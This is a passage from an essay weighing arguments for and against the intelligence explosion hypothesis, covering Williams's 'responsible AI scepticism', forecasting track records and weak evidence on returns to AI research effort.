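Williams, a philosopher, defends a kind of doubt that avoids El Louadi's mistake. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: within a few years AI will automate most AI research and greatly speed it up; superintelligence will quickly follow; and it will transform the world very soon after that. He calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't assume that human abilities have a mysterious basis that machines can't reproduce. But the sceptic starts out doubtful of the three predictions because enormous changes rarely happen within a few years.

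However, he knows of no conclusive argument against the superintelligence perspective, so sceptics have to allow that it might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The best sceptical arguments also concern only speed and scale. Self-improvement might be slower than believers expect, and superintelligence more uneven, but AI would still be developing in the direction they predict.

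Agreement about direction gives only limited support to the intelligence explosion hypothesis, because the hypothesis also depends on speed. If AI took over AI research but progress stayed steady for thirty years, the hypothesis would be false even though its believers had been right about the direction. Williams's point is stronger as policy advice, since slower progress could still bring many of the same dangers.

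He also cites the believers' record. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that score in July 2025. By contrast, a scenario that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the next five years has held up well. This is a good reason to listen to him. But successful forecasters are easier to pick out afterwards than beforehand. Most of these successes were also about what AI would be able to do, and nobody yet has a record of predicting whether progress will feed on itself.

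Calling the hypothesis refuted requires evidence as strong as calling it established does. Central estimates of the returns to research effort run from 0.4 to 1.9, and data that weak can't rule out values above 1 any better than values below it. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of an AI association in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general AI. A sceptic who treats this as proof makes the same mistake as an advocate who cites Field and colleagues' 20 out of 25 as proof.

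Evidence could still count heavily against the software version of the hypothesis, for instance if progress slowed at a company where AI had done nearly all the research for a year or two with about the same number of chips. No company is known to have reached that point.
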